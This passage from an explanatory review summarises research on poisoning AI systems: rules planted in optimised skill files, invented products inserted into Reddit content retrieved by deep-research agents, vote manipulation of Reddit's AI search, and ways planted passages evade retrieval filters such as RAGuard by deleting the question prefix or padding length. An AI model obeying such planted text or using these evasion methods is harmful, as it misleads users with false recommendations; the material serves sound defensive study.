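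A clean test can miss such a rule because none of its questions contain the tag, so the rule does no visible harm. Some attacks get past "reject on negative impact" in spam filtering the same way. SkillOpt does require an improvement, but it tests several changes together, so a planted rule can be accepted along with a useful change. In a follow-up experiment, the original instructions and a version with the planted rule both scored 17.0%. A useful change alone raised the score to 37.3%, and the same change with the planted rule scored 37.8%.

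Koh and colleagues suggest testing the effect of leaving out each change, though they did not evaluate this as a defence. The test could expose a planted rule that adds nothing to the score. But an honest correction about a rare subject might also add nothing, and the operator would then lose that correction too.

The attack failed on spreadsheet-editing tasks, and the exact rule did not survive in any of the three runs, even when the attacker also poisoned a quarter of the validation tasks. One reason was SkillOpt's instruction to the language model not to put specific cell addresses or expected values into general instructions. When the researchers relaxed this instruction, the model proposed the exact rule in every run, but the limit on the number of changes kept it out in two of the three. Neither obstacle was designed as a security measure, and both could block legitimate rules.

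An operator who finds a planted rule can at least delete it from the file. In one of the successful attacks on question answering, deleting the rule stopped all the unwanted answers and left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged.

### Checking claims against web pages that users can edit

The web covers far more subjects than a curated database, but it includes pages that anyone can change. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a paper from Cornell, examines how readily AI search tools trust users' comments. The tools it covers run many searches on a question and write a report with citations.

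The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites with user-written content, mostly Reddit. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker could choose a good page to target without knowing exactly what people would ask.

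In the main attack, the researchers added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the search-result summary of one frequently retrieved page. They changed the text on its way to the system and posted nothing online. The systems retrieved the page in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented product or business. Across all runs, the figure was 22–37%. The abstract gives the 38–51% range but does not make clear that it excludes runs in which the page never appeared.

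The attack also worked when the systems read whole Reddit threads, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. With three threads altered per topic, 18–31% of all reports mentioned the invention. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, one system recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. The researchers ran this test after moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that people were already trying such attacks.

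Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false claims online, but they did count the sources that two such systems cited. User-written pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research, so the risk may differ greatly between products. The experiments also don't show how long moderators would leave the planted comments in place.

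Votes can affect what such systems find. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search tool, three times each, and found that it strongly favored comments that were already prominent in their threads. If an operator used such a tool to check votes, an attacker could use fake accounts to push up a false comment on Reddit, then up-vote the same claim in a chatbot. The check might accept the chatbot votes because of the Reddit votes. The researchers did not test this attack. They also found that repeating a question often changed which discussions the tool retrieved, so the same vote could pass the check on one attempt and fail on the next.

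### Filters that depend on accidental clues

An operator can refuse to use pages that the public can edit. When the Cornell researchers blocked eight major sites in one system, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score does not fully capture the value of the first-hand experience that the block removes. The block would also miss attacks on sites not on the list.

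Attempts to detect the planted text were less successful. The researchers tried three tests for unnatural wording, but the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for awkward text would have removed more comments from honest users than planted ones. Looking for unusual reports didn't work either, because a poisoned report usually resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another.

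Other researchers have reported much better results for filters that screen retrieved documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) showed that some of these results depend on accidental clues in the test data. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack program, puts the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage, but a real attacker could easily delete it. When Kumar and Sahaym did so and changed nothing else, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, but RAGuard, one of the ten defences they tested, went from missing 19% of the planted passages to missing 76%.

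Length was another clue in a collection of medical texts, where the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. When the researchers padded them to a normal length with shuffled words from genuine texts, a filter they had built went from missing none of the planted passages to missing 99%.

The filter still ranked the passages fairly well. Given a random planted passage and a random genuine one, it rated the planted one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But both scores could now fall below the cut-off for rejection. With a new cut-off that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine passages, the filter would have missed 32% of the planted ones. Reporting only the ranking result would hide that the filter had stopped working at its actual setting. The same problem could affect a check that discards votes with credibility scores below a fixed level.

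Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations and found that 12 did not report how many genuine documents the filter rejected at the setting it used. Their own tests were small, with 40 questions for each of four document collections, and they had to rebuild most of the filters.

They also ran the original developers' code for another filter, TrustRAG, on PoisonedRAG's passages. For 86 of 100 questions, all five top search results were planted. TrustRAG removed nearly all the planted passages, but for 84 questions it left no documents, so the model would have had to answer from memory.
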